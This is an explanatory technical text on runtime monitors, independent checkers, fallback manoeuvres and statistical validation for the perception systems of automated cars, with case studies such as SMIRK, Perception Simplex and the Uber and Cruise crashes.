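A monitor can use reconstruction error to detect unfamiliar images without relying on the perception network. A separate network, called an autoencoder, compresses each image into far fewer numbers and then restores it. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between the original and restored pixels. Because the autoencoder learns to restore images like those in its training data accurately, a large error suggests that the image is unfamiliar.

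SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking system that runs in a simulator, shows how such a monitor affects a complete system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built it in a Swedish research project and published its full safety case in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). When the radar detects an object that the car will reach within four seconds, a YOLO network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder examines the part of the image inside the detection's bounding box, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if the detection passes every check. The monitor is meant to prevent needless braking, but if it rejects a real pedestrian by mistake, the car doesn't brake.

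The table shows its effect on objects within 80 metres. An independent team used the verification data, which contained simulated people and shapes the developers had not used.

| Data | False detections, network alone | With monitor | Missed pedestrians, network alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test (105,588 images) | 444 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification (158,066 images) | 330 | 23 | 210 | 2,972 |

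The monitor seemed to have almost no drawbacks in the developers' test, but on the verification data it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, all of them within 50 metres. Of these misses, 2,546 were images of one figure, a construction worker. The figures used for training wore casual or business clothes. YOLO had detected the worker correctly, but the monitor rejected the detections because the worker looked unfamiliar.

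SMIRK still met its requirements, which allowed the system to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It also braked in all 25 simulated pedestrian scenarios, four of them with the construction worker, though too late to avoid a collision in two. But once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it, so a single false rejection can cancel braking for the rest of the approach. Borg and colleagues also had to switch off the autoencoder for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were unreliable.

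### Plausibility rules and the FAME framework

Plausibility checks can catch errors without a model of familiar images. If a pedestrian's estimated position moves 3 metres in 0.1 seconds, the implied speed is 108 km/h, so either at least one position must be wrong or the tracker must have confused two people. Other rules can flag an object whose label changes from car to bicycle for one frame, or a nearby pedestrian who disappears without leaving the camera's view.

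Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, turn such rules into software with a framework called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment). Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a mathematical notation for how measured values may change over time. One of their examples is

$$G\big((\text{distance} < 30 \land \text{pedestrian}) \Rightarrow F_{[0,\,0.1]}(\text{confidence} > 0.8)\big)$$

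G means "always" and F means "at some point within the given interval". Whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the confidence of that classification must exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds. A code generator turns the rule into a small program that checks the network's output in every frame. In their test, this program used less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector needed.

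Yang and Wang tested a slightly different rule in the CARLA simulator. Any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres had to keep a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The YOLO detector failed the safety requirement without warning in 31 of the difficult runs, and FAME flagged 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. With only 31 failures, the 95% confidence interval for this detection rate runs from 79% to 99%. FAME raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate runs from 0% to 3.6% of runs.

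The detection rate partly reflects how the test defined failure. Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure when the detector's output broke the same kind of rule that the monitor checks. In both failures that FAME missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule for pedestrians didn't apply. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A simulator already has data on which objects are real pedestrians, but a monitor in a car would need another sensor or network to supply that information.

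Yang and Wang describe the alarms as immediate but don't report a measured delay. Any rule based on a share of frames adds some delay. If the rule covers the last 20 frames at ten frames a second and allows two of them to fall below the limit, the third triggers the alarm. The alarm then comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first bad frame, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres in that time.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

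*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) combines two monitors. The function monitor compares the outputs of different networks, and the anomaly monitor checks for unfamiliar objects and behaviour. The team, at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, tried both on a Volkswagen ID.3 that they fitted with cameras and lidar and drove in a parking lot.

The function monitor first calculates a safe zone around the car from its speed, steering angle, braking distance and size. It ignores objects outside this zone because lidar and cameras have different ranges, so their results would often differ for distant objects that don't matter yet. Inside the zone, it compares the lidar and camera results for properties such as class, distance and size, and raises an alarm if they differ by more than limits taken from a hazard analysis.

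For the test, the team put a poster of a car on a box in the vehicle's path. The camera network classified it as a truck, while the lidar network did not assign it to any vehicle class. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor raised an alarm and the vehicle made an emergency stop. With only two networks, the monitor can detect a disagreement but can't identify which network is wrong. Stopping was reasonable here because the box was a real obstacle.

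The anomaly monitor applies autoencoders and similar networks to the camera image. When a person lay down in the road, a posture missing from the training data, the monitor flagged the scene and stopped the car, and the system recorded the scene. After the team retrained the perception network with the recording, the network recognised the person in the same scene and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This shows that the recordings are useful for training, but not that the network would detect other people lying in other roads.

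Aslam and colleagues evaluated the monitors only qualitatively, testing each one separately and reporting no detection rate, false-alarm rate or delay. After an anomaly, their design switches to a simpler lidar system without neural networks, but they have not yet tested this switch.

*A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the function monitor, which compares the object lists from two networks. On a one-eighth-scale model car, it correctly raised an alarm when only one network detected a wooden dummy inside the safe zone. But the published algorithm treats two empty lists as consistent, so it raises no alarm if both networks miss the same pedestrian.

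### False alarms when errors are rare

Even an apparently accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms, because dangerous errors are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 10,000 contains a dangerous error, and a monitor catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of good frames. In a million frames, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 dangerous errors and flags 9,999 good frames, so less than 1% of its alarms are correct. At ten frames a second, the car gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

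Catching every error would only reduce the ratio to 100 false alarms for every true one. To get as many true alarms as false ones, the monitor would have to flag no more than about 1 good frame in 11,000. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 33,000 independent good cases with no false alarms. FAME's 100 ordinary runs are encouraging, but they are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate that would be a nuisance in daily driving.

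Waiting for several flags reduces false alarms. If flags were independent from frame to frame, an alarm that requires three flags in the last five frames would catch 99% of errors that last all five. The chance of a false alarm in five good frames would be about 1 in 100,000.

In practice, missed detections tend to persist from frame to frame, a problem that *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) also describes. False flags can persist too, since a construction worker who looks unfamiliar in one frame still looks unfamiliar in the next. If each false flag has a 50% chance of being followed by another, requiring three in a row only lowers the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.25%. Waiting for several flags also delays the response, as it does in a tracker.

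The other way to limit the harm from false alarms is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. With 111 false alarms for each true one, responding is worthwhile on average only if ignoring a real error would do more than about 111 times as much harm as a needless response. Emergency braking on a motorway may not meet this condition, but slowing from 50 to 45 km/h is much more likely to, and it shortens the braking distance from 16 to 13 metres. As with an obstacle that appears only in the lidar data, the car can brake harder if more evidence arrives.

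A planner can also use the monitor's score directly. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026), which doesn't concern driving, describes a method that gives the perception output less weight as its uncertainty rises and ignores it above a limit. The gradual reduction avoids a sudden change in behaviour when the score crosses a threshold.

Information about current conditions helps too, because errors are more common in some conditions than in others. If 1 in 100 frames captured in dense fog contains a dangerous error, and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, there are only 1.1 false alarms for each true one, which justifies a stronger response to the same score. But the monitor may also flag more good frames in fog, so developers have to measure its rates separately for such conditions.

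### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

The case of the construction worker illustrates the main objection to out-of-distribution monitors, that an unfamiliar input is not the same as an error. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example with small photographs of animals and vehicles. A network classified 94% of the originals correctly, and 80% after a moderate change in brightness. A monitor that rejected all the altered images would discard four correct answers for every wrong one, while a monitor that accepted them all would let through the fifth that were wrong.

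They then tested how well a perfect out-of-distribution monitor would detect errors, simulating one with the known labels for familiar and unfamiliar images. They used two network designs and 27 combinations of datasets. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained small changes designed to mislead the network. Even for new kinds of objects, where every answer is necessarily wrong, the monitor missed more than 7% of all errors in most tests, because the network also made errors on familiar images, which a better out-of-distribution monitor can't catch. It did worse on the other two groups.

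Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) likewise defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, however familiar the input. Most existing methods can still be used, but their ranking changes. Box abstraction, for instance, was clearly the most cautious of six methods when the researchers counted errors, but not when they counted unfamiliar images. It also caught 77% of errors instead of 75% when they built the boxes only from training images that the network had classified correctly.

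Even with a better test, a monitor can fail on the same inputs as the network. If the network produces the same features for a person in a pale coat as for the snow behind them, a monitor that measures distances between those features will find nothing unusual. Many feature-based monitors for object detection also check only the objects that the network detects. The one that Dario and colleagues use examines the features of each box that the network outputs, so it can't flag a pedestrian who has no box.

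A monitor can also check that expected features are present, instead of only looking for unusual ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes to identify the internal features that a runway network relies on and to discard its output when they are absent. This could catch a confident answer reached for the wrong reasons, even when the image looks normal. The check is harder to apply to pedestrian detection, because a landing aircraft always has a runway to find, whereas the absence of pedestrian features on a street usually means that there is no pedestrian.

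The more practical approach for cars is to give the monitor information that the network doesn't have. A rain sensor can detect bad conditions even if the network treats the camera image as normal. A tracker keeps a record of a pedestrian detected half a second ago, and radar can reveal an object that the network missed. Each source helps with only some errors. The rain sensor can't locate a missed pedestrian, and the tracker can't help with a person the network has never detected.

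## Independent checkers and fallback manoeuvres

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if another part of the vehicle acts on it. In a checker architecture, a capable learned system drives the car, and a simpler, independently developed component can veto its plans or apply the brakes.

Control engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. As *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it, a high-performance controller runs the system, and a verified baseline controller takes over when safety is at risk. This works as long as the baseline controller's measurements are accurate. In a car, many of those measurements come from a perception network. If the network misses a parked truck, even a verified braking controller will not brake for it, so the checker needs its own way of detecting obstacles.

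### Perception Simplex

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) built such a checker in *Perception Simplex*. Their "mission layer" is Apollo 5.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, which detects objects with neural networks. Their "safety layer" uses Depth Clustering, a geometric lidar algorithm that needs no training.

The safety layer has a much simpler job than the mission layer because it only needs to know how far away an obstacle is and which line on the road the car can't cross without hitting the obstacle, not whether it is a van or a cyclist. Underestimating the distance makes the car brake needlessly, but overestimating it is dangerous, so Bansal and colleagues allow an overestimate of at most 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance, or 1.6 metres for an obstacle 30 metres away.

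The lidar sends out a vertical stack of beams at different angles. On a flat road, neighbouring beams hit the ground at increasing distances, and a line between two neighbouring points is nearly level. When a beam hits an upright object, that line becomes steep. The algorithm treats a point as part of an obstacle if the angle changes by more than 10 degrees. A beam that leaves a sensor at height H with a downward angle ξ has the following height at distance D:

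$$h(D) = H - D\tan\xi$$

From these heights, Bansal and colleagues prove which obstacles the algorithm detects. An obstacle is detectable if two beams hit it, or if one beam hits it and the line from the last ground point is steep enough. They extend the proof to sloping surfaces, gaps beneath an obstacle, hills and measurement noise. It depends on three conditions:

- The beams must return to the sensor, which smoke, fog and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can prevent.
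- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the lidar in Waymo's public dataset, this means a little under 18 centimetres at a distance of 75 metres.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle. With the same lidar, this excludes everything closer than 6.7 metres, which other sensors have to cover.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground. Later steps, which group the points into objects and filter out noise, could in principle discard a real obstacle.

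Each time either layer updates its detections, the checker goes through each obstacle the safety layer has detected. If the mission layer has detected the obstacle too, the checker does nothing. If not, it uses the obstacle's position, speed and maximum acceleration to calculate everywhere the obstacle could move before the car could stop. If this region overlaps the car's path, the checker applies the emergency brake.

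### The speed limit behind the guarantee

The brakes can only prevent a collision if the car is slow enough to stop within the distance at which detection is certain. For a delay L and a deceleration a, a car at speed v needs a distance of vL + v²/2a. Solving for the speed gives the highest safe value for an available distance D:

$$v_{safe} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

For their simulated car, Bansal and colleagues assume a deceleration of 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 seconds, and obtain a maximum speed of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h). This implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres, although the simulated lidar has a range of 100 metres. The lidar beams spread out with distance, and at 21 metres neighbouring beams are already about half a metre apart, so a low obstacle further away may fall between them.

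The limit also depends on favourable assumptions. The safety layer's worst measured computing times add up to 0.048 seconds, and at ten scans a second the car may have to wait another 0.1 seconds for new data. Together these delays would lower the limit to about 60 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the limit would be about 47 km/h even with the original delay.

Poor visibility has a larger effect. The paper's rule of thumb is that haze cuts the lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. In haze, the simulated car's lidar would have a range of 10 metres, and the guarantee would apply only up to about 44 km/h. In dense fog, the range would be 1 metre, shorter than the distance to the lidar's first ground point, so the guarantee would not apply at any speed.

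### Test results

Bansal and colleagues first tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's dataset. Of 93,030 labelled obstacles at a suitable distance, 7,565 posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 of these as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and found no real misses. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. This is a good result, but many of the 7,565 cases are the same few objects in successive frames, and the test included no bad weather.

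The researchers then ran 2,400 simulations with a vehicle blocking the road. The car started at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s and distances of 10 to 100 metres. In one configuration Apollo drove alone, in another the car braked from the first moment, and in the third the researchers deleted obstacles from Apollo's detections and left the checker to respond. At starting speeds below 17.71 m/s, the checker did as well as braking from the first moment. Above that speed it had more collisions, though it still stopped in time in some runs.

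The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, although braking would still reduce the impact speed. The checker also responds only to objects that the mission layer misses. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps into the road. The checker brakes while the mission layer misses the deer, but releases the brakes once the mission layer detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. Their defence is that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into traffic, and that the checker can't compare the two.

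The paper contains much less evidence about needless braking. In one simulation with an obstacle in the next lane, false detections caused some extra braking but hardly affected the car's speed. The car started that run at 1 m/s, so the result is weak evidence of how often the checker would brake needlessly at normal speeds.

### ASIL decomposition

ASIL decomposition is the formal method in ISO 26262 for dividing a safety requirement between two components. Suppose a hazard analysis gives the requirement "brake for a person in the vehicle's path" the strictest grade, ASIL D. Engineers can assign it to two components, each able to fulfil it alone, and develop one or both to a lower grade. The permitted splits are C(D) with A(D), B(D) with B(D), and D(D) with QM(D). The letter in brackets is the original grade, and QM ("quality management") means that ordinary quality control is enough.

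In a split into B(D) and B(D), a camera channel and a lidar channel might each be able to trigger braking. A split into D(D) and QM(D) suits a checker architecture because the complex driving system can be rated QM while the simple checker meets the full ASIL D requirements.

Either way, the two components must be sufficiently independent. Engineers have to show that no single cause disables both and that a failure in one can't spread to the other. They examine, for instance, shared power supplies, processors, memory, clocks and software libraries. If both channels run on one chip without adequate separation, the split isn't valid. The standard also keeps the original targets for random hardware failures. For ASIL D, the target is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours for the whole function.

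All these rules address faults, so they don't cover functional insufficiencies, such as two intact networks missing the same pedestrian. In the earlier example of two channels with 5% common causes, both channels missed the same 51 objects per million. If a car passes 100 pedestrians an hour and only 1 in 1,000 joint misses is dangerous, it has roughly 5 dangerous misses per million hours, which is 500 times the ASIL D target for hardware. The inputs are invented, but the low hardware target plainly doesn't carry over to the networks.

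A QM grade for the learned half of a checker architecture doesn't mean that its errors are harmless. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) examines a driver-assistance function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Its unintended activation was rated QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remained responsible. But a perception network that wrongly classifies a road as suitable could still lead to severe injuries, and the team's analysis under ISO 21448 identified this as a hazard that needed further measures. The safety case for a checker architecture therefore rests on how many of the learned half's errors the checker catches, which the QM grade doesn't measure.

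### Checking an end-to-end network

Perception Simplex compares two lists of obstacles, but an end-to-end driving network may not produce such a list. Developers train the whole network together to turn sensor data into a planned path, or into steering and braking commands. Anything it has learned about pedestrians is spread across unlabelled internal numbers.

A checker can still examine the trajectory the network proposes, which is a series of positions and times for the next few seconds. The checker calculates the area the car would pass through and compares it with the road edges and the obstacles found by a separate detector. It also compares the planned speed with the speed limit. It can then accept the trajectory, request another or start a fallback manoeuvre.

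The checker also needs a rule for how long to wait before intervening. A car at 50 km/h needs about 19 metres to stop, including the distance it covers in a reaction time of 0.2 seconds. If an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, the checker can wait another 11 metres, or 0.8 seconds, for the network to change its plan. Waiting avoids needless interventions, but waiting the full 0.8 seconds leaves no margin, so the car will hit the obstacle if it is 2 metres closer than measured.

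A plan can be safe even if the network has missed a pedestrian, because the car's lane may happen to pass them at a safe distance. The checker therefore has to test every new plan, and its own detector has to be good enough to find the pedestrian.

Some checkers need more information from the network. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes traffic-safety rules that correct a trained network's driving commands without retraining it. In the paper's case study, task success rose by 15%. But the rules work only with networks that share their information about the scene, so they aren't fully independent of the network's perception.

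Waymo's driving model is designed to provide this kind of information. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the model's parts exchange learned features, but it also outputs objects and road layouts that other software can check. A separate validation layer in the car then verifies each trajectory. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, warns that even the best AI models still hallucinate. Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that rely on a single end-to-end system, but independent researchers have similar concerns. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes that public evidence for such systems still consists mostly of benchmark results, and that practical systems will probably need runtime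 checks.

### NVIDIA's two parallel stacks

Another approach is to run a complete conventional driving system, or stack, alongside the end-to-end network. NVIDIA does this in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a production car with driver assistance. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani writes that this "parallel classical safety stack" provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

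Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, gave the clearest public account of how the car chooses between its two driving stacks in a speech on 5 January 2026. According to Rev's transcript, *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), both stacks run at the same time and a "policy and safety evaluator" selects one, so neither directly overrides the other. Alpamayo, NVIDIA's end-to-end model, drives when the evaluator has high confidence that it can handle the situation safely. Otherwise control goes back to the classical stack, which Huang called simpler and fully traceable.

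NVIDIA's other descriptions are consistent with this but also with other designs. A diagram in a product brief from NVIDIA (2025) shows the controls receiving either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan", with labels for safety guardrails and for anomalies and uncertainty. In June 2026, NVIDIA described a layer of rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, around AI models. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions only "independent safety checks" on Alpamayo.

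None of these accounts specifies the evaluator's threshold, how it measures confidence, whether emergency braking can override a plan it has accepted, or how much training data the two stacks share. If the evaluator relies mainly on Alpamayo's own confidence, it may leave an overconfident Alpamayo in control just as Alpamayo misses a pedestrian. It might catch the error if it also compares the plan with the obstacles detected by the classical stack.

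The classical stack is also a much larger checker than the one in Perception Simplex, so there is far more to verify. Huang said that NVIDIA had spent some six or seven years building the stack. It can keep driving after a switch, whereas the checker in Perception Simplex can only brake.

### From reduced speed to a stop

Once a system can no longer rely on its normal driving, it should use the mildest response that removes the danger. Often it can continue with limits, such as a lower speed, longer following distances and no lane changes. The maximum safe speed depends on how far ahead the remaining sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. With braking at 6 m/s² and a delay of half a second, a detection range of 80 metres allows about 100 km/h. If fog reduces the range to 30 metres, the limit is 58 km/h.

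If conditions get worse, or a sensor fails completely, the car has to end the trip. Leaving the lane is usually better than stopping in it, because a stationary car on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision. But pulling over takes longer and needs more information. A car that slows from 80 km/h at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 11 seconds to stop and travels more than 120 metres. Meanwhile, it has to detect traffic behind and beside it, find a free space and check for cyclists and pedestrians.

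Stopping in the lane requires less perception. A car travelling at 50 km/h can brake to a halt in 2.3 seconds, during which it might follow the last path confirmed to be clear. But a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s can cover 3.5 metres in that time, enough to step from the pavement into the car's path, so an emergency stop with no perception is a last resort. Regulators call the manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop a minimal-risk manoeuvre, and vehicle regulations now set requirements for it.

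A supervised car can hand control to its driver, but a driverless one has to complete the fallback itself, so one failure must not disable all its perception, computing, steering and brakes. The backup lidar system in the design by Aslam and colleagues uses fixed rules to group nearby points and fit simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It would detect less than the main networks, but a car needs less information about its surroundings when it only has to slow down and stop.

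Their design also includes a remote control centre. If the car can't resolve the problem, a person there can change its driving mode, trigger a stop, steer it remotely or send someone to help. This needs a working data connection and takes time, so it is more useful for a stationary car than for one about to hit something.

A fallback plan needs checking too. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the software tests a recovery manoeuvre before starting it and keeps checking for new hazards while it runs. If it finds no acceptable manoeuvre, it brakes cautiously without requiring the braking to pass the same test. The paper acknowledges that this last resort has less assurance than a verified plan, but the car can't wait indefinitely for a manoeuvre that passes.

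### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the final report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the automated system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 100 metres away, travelling at 45 mph (72 km/h), and could have stopped within about 34 metres.

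Uber's system classified the woman as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but never predicted her path correctly. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the crash. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking if that would only make a collision less severe, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator had been looking down at a phone and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

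Braking at 6 m/s² throughout those last 1.2 seconds would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 30 km/h, ignoring brake response time. The woman might still have died, but the risk of death falls steeply as impact speed decreases.

The car also had an independent checker. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was in use. Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reports that Uber told investigators it disabled emergency braking under computer control to reduce the potential for erratic behaviour. Needless braking is a problem in a test car, but Uber's solution left one distracted person as the only protection. The company had also stopped using a second operator, which the NTSB criticised as a loss of redundancy.

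Bansal and colleagues cite the Tempe crash as a reason for their work, but Perception Simplex might not have prevented it. If the woman remained on the mission layer's list, as the continuous tracking suggests, the checker would have counted her as detected and would not have applied the brakes. A checker that examined the planned path would have been more likely to prevent the crash, because the path led straight towards her.

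### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Fortune (2024) reports that the taxi then misclassified the crash as a side impact and pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

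Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three critical errors after that collision: the system failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the taxi had hit her and miscalculated the taxi's own position. With correct information, the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. Outside engineers can't check every detail, because the published version of Exponent's report is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes.

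Pulling over is a sensible fallback after a minor side impact because it clears the road. Here it caused further injury because the system had misdescribed the crash. A person under the car is also very hard to detect, since roof-mounted sensors can't see there and the roof lidar in Perception Simplex has no ground points that close to the car.

A simpler rule would be for the vehicle to stay still after any collision that might involve a person, until someone confirms that it is safe to move. This would sometimes block a lane unnecessarily, and it would need an exception for dangers such as fire. But blocking a lane is much less harmful than dragging someone, and the system wouldn't have to work out exactly what happened.

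### Too simple or too complex

One criticism of checkers is that a simple one can't judge a complex scene, so it either misses dangers or keeps braking for harmless things such as steam. A checker that can judge the scene needs much of the same technology as the system it checks, so engineers have to show that it can be trusted too.

Both problems occur in practice. Perception Simplex has clear limits that engineers can calculate, but it can't predict that a pedestrian will step into the road. By contrast, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes Waymo's validation layer as a separate, AI-based system that checks trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques such as reinforcement learning. Waymo also states that its main driving model produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the validation layer relies on these signals,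 an error in the main model could affect both, and Waymo hasn't published enough detail to rule this out.

Needless braking also limits how cautious a simple checker can be. Suppose a driving system makes one dangerous error per million kilometres and the checker prevents 90% of such errors. If the checker brakes hard needlessly once every 10,000 kilometres, and 1 in 1,000 of these events causes a rear-end collision, it adds 0.1 collisions per million kilometres and prevents 0.9. If it brakes needlessly once every 1,000 kilometres, it adds 1 collision, more than it prevents, though rear-end collisions are often less severe than hitting a pedestrian. Developers also have a reason to switch off a checker this intrusive, as Uber did.

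The dilemma is less serious if the work is divided between checkers. A simple checker can have full control of the brakes but act only when a solid obstacle is in the path and little stopping distance remains. A more complex checker can examine predictions and traffic rules and can reject a plan or reduce speed, but it can't cancel the simple checker's braking. An error in the complex checker can still cause a needless slowdown or let a bad plan through, but it can't disable the protection against solid obstacles.

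Even with this arrangement, both checkers may fail to recognise that a pedestrian is about to run into the road, and by the time she is in the car's path it may be too late to stop. The most reliable remedy is to drive more slowly where people are close to the road, which does not require predicting what any particular person will do.

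## Showing that a hedge works

Most of the tests described so far took place in simulators, on recorded images or in a few staged scenes. A manufacturer that relies on a hedge in traffic also needs to know how often it fails there. The ASIL D hardware target of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours gives a rough idea of how low that rate may need to be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. It gets through all of them without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. If this is below 5% for some value of p, a clean test would be surprising at that value, so testers who see no failures can rule it out with 95% confidence. The highest value they can't rule out is

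$$p_{max} \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under the statistical rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on a failure rate is about three divided by the number of failure-free trials. After 300 such trials, the limit is 1%. Showing a rate below one in 100 million hours takes about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34 years for 1,000 cars driving day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 474 million hours. In principle, the count also restarts with every software update, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't.

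Gottschalk and colleagues estimate from 2019 accident figures that average human drivers in Germany cover at least 250 million kilometres for each death they cause. They require the automated car to be ten times safer and allow perception errors to cause at most half of the remaining deaths. With the factor of 3 for 95% confidence, the test distance is 250 million × 10 × 2 × 3, or 15 billion kilometres. One labelled image every 10 metres makes 1.5 trillion images. At five minutes per image and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year. This is their most favourable case. Aslam and colleagues cite a figure of 6.62 billion kilometres for highway driving alone.

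The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues for counting only the sensing errors that would make the car break a verifiable safety rule, such as keeping a safe distance. Failing to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away would not count. Counting fewer errors makes a low failure rate easier to achieve, but demonstrating a given rate still takes the same number of hours.

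### Testing two channels separately

Mobileye proposed a way to avoid most of this testing in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The target there is one accident caused by a sensing mistake in a billion hours. Checking it directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. The paper instead proposes three subsystems, each using a different technology, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. It allows for some dependence between them through a factor c:

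$$P(\text{both fail}) \le c \cdot P(\text{A fails}) \cdot P(\text{B fails})$$

When each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p, the majority misses it with probability at most 3cp², because any of three pairs could fail together. Here c is 1 if the failures are independent. False alarms add up to another 3cp². The paper concludes that testing each subsystem on the order of 100,000 examples could replace a test on a billion.

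The arithmetic is simpler for Mobileye's two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours (10,000 × 10,000). By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free hours show with 95% confidence that a channel fails no more than once in 10,000 hours. For both limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each channel needs about 37,000 failure-free hours. A channel that failed once in 10,000 hours would on average fail three times in a 30,000-hour test, so it has to be considerably better than that to have a good chance of passing.

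Mobileye's *True Redundancy* gives figures of the same order, with tens of thousands of hours needed to validate a channel and hundreds of millions needed for a system that fuses its sensors early. The company expects to save this time with every software update.

Mobileye has extended the idea to decisions that don't suit a vote, such as where the lane runs. A primary system predicts the lane and a "guardian" checks whether the prediction is valid. If the guardian rejects it, the car uses a fallback system's prediction. A wrong result requires at least two of the three to fail, so the error probability is again proportional to p² if the failures are independent.

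Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) use similar arithmetic in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the approach behind BMW's Personal Pilot L3. That system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. In an illustrative example, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 pedestrians. They estimate each sensor's miss probability as (misses + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives about 1 in 1,000 even for the sensor that missed none. Two-out-of-three voting then fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the complete system to reach the same estimate would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. Werling and colleagues assume that the sensors fail independently only in this first analysis, and later model the causes of failure that sensors share.

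### Where independence enters

The two-channel calculation multiplies the channels' failure probabilities per hour, and the result depends on the choice of an hour. One failure in 10,000 hours is one in 36 million seconds. Multiplying the probabilities per second gives a joint failure once in 360 billion hours, 3,600 times rarer than the hourly calculation gives for the same channels. If failures were brief and independent from second to second, the hourly calculation would overestimate the rate of joint failure. But it still assumes that a failure of one channel doesn't change the other channel's chance of failing in the same hour.

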